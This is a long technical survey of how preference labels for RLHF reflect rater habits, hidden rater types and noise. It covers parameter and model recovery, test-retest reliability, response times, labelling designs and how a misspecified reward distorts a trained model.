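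Suppose two people both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. The robot starts seven steps from the treasure. Clip A shows it taking one step away, to the left edge of the grid, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The first person thinks the edge is a dead end and expects eight more steps after A and five after B. Including the steps shown, the totals are −9 and −7, so this person prefers B. The second person believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and might expect only two more steps after A. That raises A's total to −3, so this person prefers A.

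If the grid does not really wrap around, then under the regret model of Knox and colleagues, choosing A would indicate that the person values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's model can instead explain the choice by a false belief, because some pairs of clips end in the same place. V is the same for both clips in such a pair, so choices between them depend only on the rewards along the way.

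Their theorem mainly assumes that a reward function describes the person's preferences between whole futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. It also assumes that the starting point of the imagined future makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, if r and V together reproduce all the person's choices, then r correctly expresses their goals. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assumptions greatly restrict the planner.

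A habit would violate the second assumption, because a habitual rater may choose a clip for reasons unrelated to any future they imagine. A developer who fitted this model anyway would attribute at least part of the habit to r or V. The method also helps little with single answers from a language model. Each answer leaves the conversation in a different state, so the developer can infer only the sum of r and V from the labels.

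### Hidden types of rater

Labels reveal even less when a developer combines many raters and does not know who gave which label. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a simple proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half of the raters value certain features and the other half dislike them equally strongly. For every pair, the two groups' probabilities of choosing a given answer add up to 1, so the combined raters choose each answer half the time. If each rater labels only one pair, the labels look the same as they would if every rater were indifferent, however many raters there are.

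Offering three answers at once can distinguish raters with opposing preferences from indifferent ones. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length, and each step up in length adds 2 to the log odds for half the raters and subtracts 2 for the rest. Together they choose the short answer 44% of the time, the medium one 12% and the long one 44%. Indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that choices among three options identify the whole distribution of preferences if the options vary enough and raters' tastes are unrelated to the options they see.

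Using sets of three instead of pairs may bring only a modest practical gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Their method predicted the choices of the two opposite types with 52% and 55% accuracy when trained on pairs, and 58% for both when trained on sets of three. Training on data that identified each rater's type raised accuracy to 76% and 77%. Collecting many varied pairs from each rater can also identify individual preferences in principle, but the number required grows with the number of features in the reward model.

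Other results confirm the importance of knowing who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method that minimises a sum over individual labels, as the usual fitting procedure does, can reliably estimate how much rewards vary between raters. More generally, *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2026) shows that combined choices identify hidden types only if the types behave differently enough.

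Asking the same rater about the same pair twice provides some of the missing information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, note that an even split could come from two groups with firm opposite views, from people who each answer at random, or from people with no preference who are forced to choose. They prove that subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves from the rate at which two different raters disagree measures lasting differences between people. A "no preference" option would identify the raters who don't have a preference.

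Lasting differences between raters can still come from habit. Suppose half of the raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters disagree on 50% of comparisons, while one rater asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time. The 18-point gap shows that raters differ consistently, but it would be the same whether they had opposite tastes or opposite settled habits.

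## Recovering the parameters from realistic amounts of data

Unlimited labels in their original order would reveal some habits that a few hundred labels would not. Before relying on an estimate of κ, the weight of habit, a developer can simulate habitual raters and check whether the fitting method finds their habits.

### Testing the method on simulated raters

The basic check is parameter recovery, in which a researcher simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to those choices and compares the fitted values with the original ones. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends doing this over the range of values expected in real people. In its example, simulated learners chose 1,000 times between two options, and fitting recovered the inverse temperature β accurately only between about 1 and 10. A researcher can't distinguish very high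 values of β from the choices alone because they produce almost identical behaviour.

The guide also shows why a developer who cares only about reward might still want to model habit. When the simulated learners favoured one side, a model without a side bias gave poor estimates of β and the learning rate. Adding a parameter for the bias greatly improved both estimates.

A rough calculation suggests what recovery would show for the rater who chooses lists 80% of the time, with κ = 1.5. Suppose the developer knows the step size α, but has to estimate both κ and the rater's liking for lists. Standard approximations from time-series statistics give these average estimates of κ, with their typical random error:

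| Labels from the rater | Slow habit (α = 0.01) | Fast habit (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.0 ± 1.4 | 1.3 ± 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 1.4 ± 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |

The random error is large for the slow habit because habit strength, H, barely changes, so the developer has little variation to learn from. The estimates are also too low on average because the developer uses the same labels to calculate how often the rater usually chooses lists. Any stretch with more lists than usual must then be balanced by stretches with fewer. This looks like a tendency to alternate, and with 500 labels it can outweigh a real habit. The approximations are least accurate in that case, so a developer should simulate it. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, the range where the problem matters.

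Even a successful recovery is a best case, because the simulated raters follow the model exactly and real ones do not.

### Telling one model from another

Model recovery tests whether the method can identify the model that generated the data. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset and counts how often each one is selected. The results form a confusion matrix.

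Suppose a developer simulates Boltzmann raters and habitual raters, with 500 labels each. The habit model has one extra parameter, and the developer uses the Bayesian information criterion, a common score that penalises extra parameters. If the estimated habit is typically 2.3 standard errors from zero, the confusion matrix is approximately:

| Simulated rater | Boltzmann model wins | Habit model wins |
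|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Habitual | 57.5% | 42.5% |

The method identifies 42.5% of habitual raters and mistakes 1.3% of Boltzmann raters for habitual ones. If the two types are equally common, a rater whose labels favour the habit model has a 97% chance of being habitual (42.5/(42.5 + 1.3)), while a rater whose labels favour the Boltzmann model has only a 63% chance of being a Boltzmann rater. If only one rater in ten is habitual, the 97% falls to just under 80%.

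The guide reports a similar imbalance for a model that combines learned values with a record of past choices. When the simulated choices were fairly random, the method correctly identified this model only 30% of the time, but when it selected this model, the selection was 97% likely to be correct. Recovery improved when the simulated choices were less random.

Choosing the simpler model can be right. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that simple and complicated processes can generate the same data, in which case a good method should pick the simple one. Leaving out a barely detectable habit does little harm to predictions of one rater's choices. But if many raters share a weak habit, such as favouring longer answers, it can still distort the reward that a developer learns from all of them.

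### Repetition that looks like unequal learning

Psychologists have already confused repeating choices with learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Some people seem to learn in this uneven way, so failures barely lower the value of their usual choice and they keep making it. Someone who repeats choices regardless of the outcome can behave in much the same way.

Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that fitting a model without repetition can make repetition look like unequal learning. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, also found the reverse. They simulated people who learned unequally but had no tendency to repeat themselves, and fitting a model that included repetition but not unequal learning made them appear to have such a tendency.

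A joint model with both processes mostly separated them, and its parameter estimates were close to the true values. Model comparison also picked the correct model in every case except simulated people who both repeated themselves and had a confirmation bias.

Sugawara and Katahira then tested 143 people online. In a model without a repetition term, people seemed to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. This difference disappeared when the model included a gradually fading record of past choices, but not when it included only the last choice. The results were mostly the same in data from 20 people, which other researchers had interpreted as evidence of unequal learning. In a third dataset, from 16 people, the unequal learning remained and the estimated tendency to repeat choices was close to zero.

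This is a reason to fit H to preference labels as well as running the simpler test based on the previous label. A model that includes only the previous label may attribute longer-lasting repetition to something else, such as the reward.

Sugawara and Katahira also recovered their parameters well, with correlations of 0.75 or more between the true and fitted values from only 192 choices in each version of the task. Their task made this easier by introducing new options in each session, so people's records of past choices started afresh. A rater with a settled habit provides much less variation than this.

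Other tasks can be less informative. Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, compared 29 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 17 with problem gambling and 34 healthy volunteers. When they simulated data from a model with both unequal learning rates and repetition, their method identified that model with probability 0.47 and chose a simpler model, with repetition but only one learning rate, with probability 0.37. They therefore left the fuller model out of the main analysis, after checking that including it did not change the group differences.

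When participants tried to win points, the model with unequal learning fitted best. Both patient groups learned less from worse-than-expected outcomes than the volunteers did. When participants tried to avoid losses, the model with repetition fitted best, and the groups did not clearly differ. But the repetition term covered only the last choice, and Sugawara and Katahira had found that insufficient. Some of the apparent unequal learning could therefore be longer-lasting repetition, although a simpler analysis of the last three choices found no reliable group difference in repetition.

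A rater who learns little from failed quality checks would look much like one with a strong habit, so it could be hard to tell them apart. This problem doesn't arise when raters get no feedback, because they can't learn more from success than from failure if they never find out which occurred.

### Measuring a person twice

Whether a developer can measure a rater's κ once and use it to correct later labels depends partly on how stable κ is. The closest evidence comes from psychology, where the results vary widely.

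In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) studied 554 young people who played the two-step task twice, about 18 months apart. The weight on planning, w, correlated at only 0.16 to 0.21 between the two occasions. Part of the problem was imprecise measurement. In simulations with 200 trials, the usual length of the task, the true and fitted values of w correlated at 0.61. With 1,000 trials, the correlation rose to 0.82.

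Adding response times raised the correlation at 200 trials to 0.90. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so response times give information about the values behind a choice. In this task, planners reach the better pair of final options more often after a common transition than after a rare one, so they tend to choose faster after common transitions. Recovery of the repetition parameter also improved, from 0.82 to 0.91. But the stability of w in the real participants did not improve, at 0.14 to 0.20.

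*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reported much better results for 20 people who played the same task once a week for five weeks. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements of each person agree perfectly, was 0.95 overall and 0.71 to 0.90 for individual parameters. But precision was low, with an overall standard deviation of 106% of the mean.

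In Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, 115 people repeated five tasks after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43 when the researchers fitted each session separately and 0.64 when they fitted both together. For one task, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero under either method.

### Why the reliability figures differ

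Grosskurth and colleagues report the reliability of a person's average over all five sessions. A standard formula, R/(5 − 4R), converts a five-session reliability R to the reliability of one session. This lowers the range for individual parameters from 0.71–0.90 to 0.33–0.64, which is similar to what Pike and colleagues report.

Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, explain most of the remaining puzzle. If the estimates are equally accurate in both sessions, then

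retest correlation = stability × accuracy²

Stability is the correlation between people's true parameters in the two sessions. Accuracy is the correlation between true and estimated parameters within one session, and parameter recovery can approximate this correlation.

Fitting both sessions together lets a researcher estimate stability directly, so the average of 0.64 may mainly show that people's true parameters were fairly stable, without showing that any one person's estimate was precise. The two averages in Pike and colleagues' study are compatible. With a stability of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.82, the formula gives a retest correlation of 0.43.

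*Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task* argues that joint fitting does not automatically inflate reliability, because reliability in that study improved substantially only when the model of each person's choices was also well specified. The zeros in Pike and colleagues' study also support this. But a joint fit can estimate stability correctly and still leave individual estimates imprecise. Researchers can also misuse a joint fit by correlating each person's single best estimate across sessions. According to *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, simulations show that this inflates reliability, so researchers should use the full range of plausible values.

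The formula also raises doubts about the benefit of response times. When w is estimated from choices alone, Shahar and colleagues' figures imply that its stability was about 0.5 (0.19/0.61²). When response times are added, the same calculation gives about 0.2. The participants were the same, so the two results should be similar. Most likely they differ because the simulations overstate how accurately w can be estimated, especially for the model with response times. Response times may still help with raters, but a developer should check this by measuring real raters twice.

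A rater's parameters may also not carry over to a different kind of work. Pike and colleagues compared parameters that play the role of β in different tasks. The strongest correlation was 0.23, and it rose to 0.35 when they fitted the two tasks together. A κ measured while someone sorts tweets may therefore be a poor predictor of how that person compares chatbot answers.

### Practice changes the parameters

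Even a highly reliable parameter can change too much between sessions to be reused. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, asked 103 online workers to learn which robots needed repair. After three days, the workers' sensitivity to outcomes, which plays the role of β, had almost tripled. The average correlations between sessions were still high, at 0.90 for rewards and 0.97 for punishments, because they depend on people's ranks, which mostly stayed the same.

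A developer who measured β = 1 in a rater's first session and kept using it after the true value had risen to 3 would overestimate every difference in reward threefold. Habit strength should also change with practice, so the developer would need to update H with each label even if κ stayed constant.

Practice made other parameters less reliable. Most workers got nearly everything right after the first session, perhaps because they had learned that each robot needing repair had a counterpart that did not. This left little variation from which to estimate their bias towards acting for rewards, and the reliability of those estimates fell as low as 0.38. Zorowitz and colleagues redesigned the task with more robots and no predictable pairing, and tested it on a new group of 110 people. Practice effects shrank and reliability rose to between 0.70 and 0.99. Grosskurth and colleagues also found that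 learning rates fell over the five weeks, but the balance between planning and cached values did not clearly change.

### Separating β from κ

The human study closest to preference labelling is Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*. Seventy-two volunteers rated everyday rewards, punishments and efforts, such as getting a chocolate cookie or climbing five flights of stairs, and chose between them. The model assigned each item a hidden value and used a logistic function to turn values into answers, as in RLHF.

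In simulations, the average values of rewards, punishments and efforts were recovered well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.91, but the correlation for β in choices between two items was only 0.04. A developer may therefore learn a good deal from a dataset about what people value but almost nothing about β.

When β is this uncertain, it is safer to report the size of a habit in log odds, because its size in units of reward depends on β.

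Even with the scale of reward fixed, κ and β can be hard to estimate separately. If longer answers are usually better, a habit of choosing them mostly agrees with good judgement. When the quality gap and the effect of habit correlate at 0.8, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8, times as many labels to estimate either weight as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. Randomising the answers' positions largely avoids this problem for a habit of choosing one side. Labels on pairs with an obvious winner also provide little information about κ. A choice the rater makes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information about habit as an even choice.

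### Borrowing information from other raters

Hierarchical fitting estimates each rater's κ together with the average κ and its spread across raters. The distribution across raters serves as a prior, which pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the average. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, a study of reversal learning, recommends using hierarchical fitting by default and found that complex models were less reliable than simple ones.

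Suppose κ averages 0.5 across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one rater's own labels suggest 1.5. The weight on that rater's estimate is

0.5²/(0.5² + error²)

The random error for the fast habit after 500 labels is 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.61 and a combined estimate of 1.11. An error of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.34 and a combined estimate of 0.84.

A prior cannot supply information that is missing from a rater's labels. Katahira and colleagues show that when everyone's estimates are equally precise, a prior does not change the retest correlation, because it moves all the estimates by the same fraction. In a simulated population where half the people had precise estimates and half did not, the prior raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.66 by reducing the influence of the imprecise half. If those people were inattentive raters, the higher correlation would be little evidence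 of how well the developer had measured them.

The average κ is easier to estimate than any one rater's. With 100 raters and an error of 0.7 for each, the error in the average is about 0.09. But averaging does not remove the downward error in the earlier table, because that error affects every rater in the same direction. A hierarchical model can reduce it by also estimating how much raters differ in how much they like lists, and simulations can show how much error remains.

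Comparing groups takes more people. Shahar and colleagues simulated two groups that differed moderately in w, with 200 trials per person. They detected the difference in only 11% of simulated studies with 100 people per group, and in 53% of those with 500 per group. A developer testing whether new guidelines weaken habits would do better to compare the same raters before and after the change, with other raters as a control for practice.

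The distribution of κ may be enough for training a reward model on many raters' labels. The developer can average over each rater's plausible values, which avoids treating every rater as equally habitual. Deciding whether to retrain or exclude a particular rater requires a precise estimate of that rater's κ. For a slow habit, that could take 10,000 labels, and the rater's tastes or working conditions may well have changed by then.

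## Collecting labels that separate habit from preference

A developer who controls how raters work can make a slow habit vary more and so measure it with fewer labels. The steps below start with the cheapest.

| Step | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record who gave each label, in what order, when, and how long it took | Little, apart from protecting raters' identities | Times include reading, interruptions and any other questions on the page |
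| Randomise the sides of the answers, and the order of pairs separately for each rater | Almost nothing | Habits of content, such as choosing longer answers, remain |
| Repeat some pairs days later, half of them with the sides swapped | One extra label per repeat | Raters may remember their first answer |
| Vary the timing and length of breaks | Idle time, or pay for other work | Raters' standards may change while they are away |
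| Change the rubric partway through | Two groups of raters, and many labels under a rubric the developer will drop | Raters may keep following the old rubric for reasons other than habit |

### Records, random sides and repeated pairs

The first step is to record data that nobody can reconstruct later. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) describe response times as essentially free to collect, but note that standard preference datasets for language models omit them. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets also rarely ask the same person about the same output twice. They suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help, though nobody knows how small it could be.

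*SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, collected its labels carefully. The researchers randomised the sides for every pair, shuffled the 200 comparisons for each group of annotators and let people take breaks. They also discarded the answers of anyone who chose the same side almost every time. Discarding these answers is sensible for comparing models, but it removes the strongest side habits from the data, so a developer who studies habit should flag these raters and keep their labels.

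Repeated pairs can reveal a side habit. Take the rater from the earlier example, who picks the better answer 80% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. If the sides stay the same, the rater gives the same answer twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the first kind of pair and 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the second, or 60% overall. If the sides swap, the rate falls to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. In general,

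agreement with the same sides − agreement with swapped sides = (p_L − p_R)²

where p_L and p_R are the probabilities of picking the better answer when it is on the left and on the right. The gap is zero for a rater who ignores position, however inconsistent that rater is. A fixed side bias produces the same gap as a habit, so the developer still needs the order of the labels to tell them apart.

The main worry is that raters will remember their earlier answers. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, avoided showing people the same pairs in reverse order because they might recall their earlier judgements. If raters remembered and repeated their answer on a third of the pairs, both agreement rates would rise and the gap between them would shrink from 16 points to 11. Waiting before repeating the comparisons helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated comparisons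 after three days favoured the same answer only 68% of the time, so they can't have been relying on memory throughout.

To study a habit of choosing longer answers, the developer has to change the answers themselves, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *JudgmentBench*. Lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. They chose the better document 66.9% of the time, but it was usually also the longer one. The researchers therefore rewrote the worse document in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge the new pairs.

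Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, it amounts to 11 of the 17 percentage points. They don't call this a bias, because careful legal work covers more exceptions and so needs more words. Their method separates length from other aspects of quality, but a lawyer who values length and one who chooses longer documents out of habit would give the same answers.

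### Breaks and planned runs

Breaks help separate a settled habit from effects that wear off. Under the repetition rule, H changes only when the rater makes a choice, so the habit should persist through an hour's break. Fatigue and any tendency to repeat the last few clicks should fade in that time. The developer should schedule the breaks at random, because raters who choose their own breaks will probably stop when they are tired.

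A developer can also create runs deliberately. Some raters, chosen at random, would see 20 pairs with an obvious winner on the left, while the others would see the winners on the right. Both groups would then judge the same evenly matched pairs. With κ = 1.5 and a fast habit (α = 0.1), the first group's H would rise from 0 to 0.88, and they would choose left 79% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group. With a slow habit (α = 0.01), the figures would be 57% and 43%. One drawback is that raters may reasonably conclude from the run that one side tends to have the better answer.

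### How many labels a test needs

The simplest test for a side habit counts how often two consecutive labels fall on the same side. With random sides and a rater who has no overall lean, they match half the time. Suppose that habit raises this to 53%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of consecutive pairs of labels required is

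n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)]² / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

If the true rate were 55%, about 780 would be enough, while a rate of 51% would take nearly 20,000.

A rater with a fixed lean towards one side also matches the previous label more than half the time. If the rater chooses left with probability p, regardless of earlier labels, the probability of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is 53% for p = 0.62. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators chose the option labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of pairs, perhaps partly because it was better. At those rates, the baseline for matches would be 50.2% to 58%.

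Pooling raters can hide their individual side biases. If half of them choose left 62% of the time and the other half choose right 62% of the time, the pooled data show no bias, yet two labels from the same rater still match 53% of the time. The developer should calculate a separate baseline for each rater.

This test is much better at finding fast habits than slow ones. If the answers are always equally good and κ = 1.5, a habit with α = 0.1 raises the rate of matches to about 57%. With α = 0.01, a single click barely changes H, so the rate is only about 51% and the developer would need more than 20,000 pairs of labels to detect the habit.

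### What response times can add

Most work on response times in preference learning uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. Evidence for one answer or the other builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary, b or −b, and the person chooses. The average speed of this drift, v, is the difference in reward. The model predicts that

P(A over B) = σ(2bv) and average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

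where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2b. With b = 1, a slight preference of v = 0.5 gives a 73% chance of choosing A and an average time of 0.92 units. A stronger preference of v = 1.5 gives 95% and 0.60 units.

These times can reveal preferences that votes alone do not show. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (v = −1.5). A receives 53% of the labels, although the average preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.10, in favour of B. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together recover this average even if every rater is anonymous and gives only one label. They assume all raters share the same boundary. They tested the method on simulations and on people's choices between money now and money later.

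*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that a system trained to adapt to new people from their choices alone cannot do so in general, and that adding response times makes this possible under a drift-diffusion model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a training method in which small errors in modelling response times do not bias the learned reward.

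Habitual choices are fast, so these methods, which all treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, could mistake a rater's habits for their strongest preferences. In the model, if evidence starts midway between the boundaries, a rater's fast decisions on a given pair favour A in the same proportion as their slow ones. A habit that gives one option a head start breaks this pattern, because it most influences the fastest decisions. A developer could therefore use evenly matched pairs to check whether a rater favours longer answers more when deciding quickly.

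In practice, reading time may hide the difference. Seven annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The slips that Oh and Collins observed had faded within two and a half seconds, so a head start that short would be undetectable in reading times this long.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of language-model comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They compared times only within each worker's own labels, since some people are always slower. In simulations, their method needed 61% to 83% of the usual data, but on MultiPref the response times were no use as a measure of preference strength. The researchers suspect this is because workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge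 several categories and justify their choices. A developer might get more useful times by measuring only from when the rater opens the second answer to when they click their choice, before any further questions.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer is more direct, but it raised Kaufmann and colleagues' score on a standard test of reward models by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement between raters raised it by 3 points. Neither measure reliably guards against habit, because a habitual choice may feel certain and many raters may share the same habit.

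Raters could also be required to give reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two answers and marked the passages they liked and disliked. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than a plain comparison. Marking passages might interrupt a habit by sending raters back to the text, or it might just lead them to find reasons for a choice they had already made.

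### Changing the rubric partway through

A developer could make a feature of the answers worthless to raters, as the classic devaluation experiment made a food worthless to rats. No published study appears to have tried this.

Suppose raters start with a rubric that favours answers ending with a bulleted summary. After several hundred comparisons, they get a new rubric under which summaries no longer count for or against an answer. They then compare answers that are identical except that one has a summary. A second group, new to the task, sees only the new rubric and judges the same pairs. The developer should recruit everyone together and assign them to groups at random, because long-serving raters may differ from newcomers in other ways. The developer should give no feedback after the change, for the same reason that the rats' lever delivered no food during the test.

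If the fresh raters choose the answer with a summary 50% of the time and the experienced raters choose it 71% of the time, some effect of the experienced raters' earlier work has persisted. A habit with κ = 1.5 and H = 0.6 would produce this difference. With α = 0.01, the 71% would fall to about 66% over the next 100 comparisons. But other explanations also predict some persistence.

| Explanation | How to check it |
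|---|---|
| Habit | Vary the amount of practice under the old rubric. More practice should produce more persistence. |
| Misunderstanding | Ask raters to explain the new rule in their own words. |
| Disagreement with the rubric | Ask whether summaries should still count, and let raters review some choices without time pressure. |
| Slow learning | Include raters with very little practice under the old rubric. Slow learners should persist even then. |

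Repeated pairs cannot replace the check for misunderstanding because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent. Stored values from earlier quality checks are also hard to rule out because, like habits, they can grow with practice and outlast a change of rubric. The developer can avoid them by giving no feedback under either rubric.

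To detect a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% power, the developer would need about 390 labels per group if the labels were independent. But labels from one person tend to resemble each other. If each rater gives 50 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 1,350 labels per group, or 27 raters.

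A negative result would be hard to interpret. Attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them have mostly failed, and Nebe and colleagues suggest that the usual tests are too conspicuous and the training too short. Announcing a new rubric also draws attention to the feature that raters might otherwise choose without thinking. Retesting them a week later, when the announcement is no longer fresh, would be fairer, provided they haven't practised the new rubric in the meantime.

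### Changing the rater instead of the model

Developers could also keep the model unchanged and train people to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. They first taught participants how the game awards points, so that participants would know the true reward. Participants then compared short clips of a van's route. The researchers wanted some of them to judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, and others by regret, the shortfall from the best available route.

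The researchers tried three methods. The first displayed each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, which a real developer could not do without already knowing the reward. The second taught people to calculate that quantity and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. This table shows how often people's choices agreed with the intended rule.

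| Method | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Sum | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Sum | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Sum | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Sum | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the other experiments had only nine or ten. Training worked well in the original game. When people moved to a new game, those who had learned to calculate regret did no better than the control group. They also found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the sum, which suggests that the training had tired them. Changing the question helped only with the sum. In a version of the game that involved chance, new questions produced no significant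 shift towards the intended rules.

After people were trained on the sum, their choices fitted that rule much better, but the reward functions learned from those choices often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the choice of clips. When two clips have the same number of steps, the labels cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Adding 50 artificial comparisons, in which one clip reached the goal early, improved the results.

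People trained on the sum reported agreeing with the rule they had learned less often than people trained on regret did, averaging 4.2 versus 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. A rater who follows a rule while disagreeing with it produces consistent labels that reflect the training more than the rater's preferences.

For single answers from a language model, the sum and regret usually make the same predictions, so these rules matter less than the methods. A developer worried about habit could train raters to read both answers in full, keep the current rubric on screen, and ask them which answer fits it better. This would improve the data if it stopped raters from making choices they would reject on reflection.

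Training raters could make their labels more consistent without making them better evidence of what the raters prefer. If a company taught its raters to choose the longer answer whenever they were unsure, they would agree with each other more often and the Boltzmann rule would fit their labels more closely, but the reward model would learn that length is valuable. A rule that raters follow for several hundred comparisons could also become a new habit. A developer can guard against this by checking labels against something the training did not teach, such as whether the chosen answers are factually correct, or which answers the raters prefer when they have plenty of time and no rule to follow.

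## Comparing the habit model with the Boltzmann model

Developers would replace the Boltzmann model to train better AI systems, so a fair comparison has to measure the quality of the systems trained with each model. The usual test only measures how well each model predicts hidden labels after being fitted to the rest. A harmful habit in a rater can make almost no difference to the result.

Take the rater who chooses answers with lists 80% of the time, partly out of a slow habit (κ = 1.5, α = 0.01). The Boltzmann model puts the reward for a list at 1.39, although the rater's true reward is 0.49. On pairs that differ only in the list, it gives the rater's actual choices an average probability of 60.6%. The correct habit model gives them 60.7%. (Both are geometric averages, because fitting works by multiplying probabilities.)

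### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

An early experiment shows that a model's accuracy in predicting people's behaviour can differ greatly from its accuracy in inferring their rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewarding squares. One kind planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Each kind also had a noisy version, making 12 in all. The paper tested whether a neural network could learn how people plan, so that nobody would have to assume it.

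They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann planning | 79.7% |
| Learn how people plan from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planning and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planning and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

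The method that learned everything from scratch predicted moves best. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves on new grids, compared with 60% to 64% for the other networks. Its reward score was the same for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that it had learned to predict moves without using the reward.

Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning algorithm in place of the network. It predicted only 26% of the perfect planner's moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, yet it scored 98.1% on reward. They concluded that using a network reduced performance by more than learning people's biases improved it. That is true for the perfect planner. But the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% across all 12 kinds of people and scored below 10% for two of the noisy ones, so a precise model of the wrong kind of person can do worse than a rough model that adapts to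 the person.

Training can magnify an error in the reward. Suppose a language model includes lists in half of its answers, and a rater who slightly dislikes lists (−0.29) chooses them 80% of the time out of habit. The Boltzmann model again infers a reward of 1.39. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the ideal trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

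starting probability × exp(inferred reward/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 94%, and average quality falls by 0.13. The model would have been better without this training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the general case, in which the reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature, and gives an example where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive.

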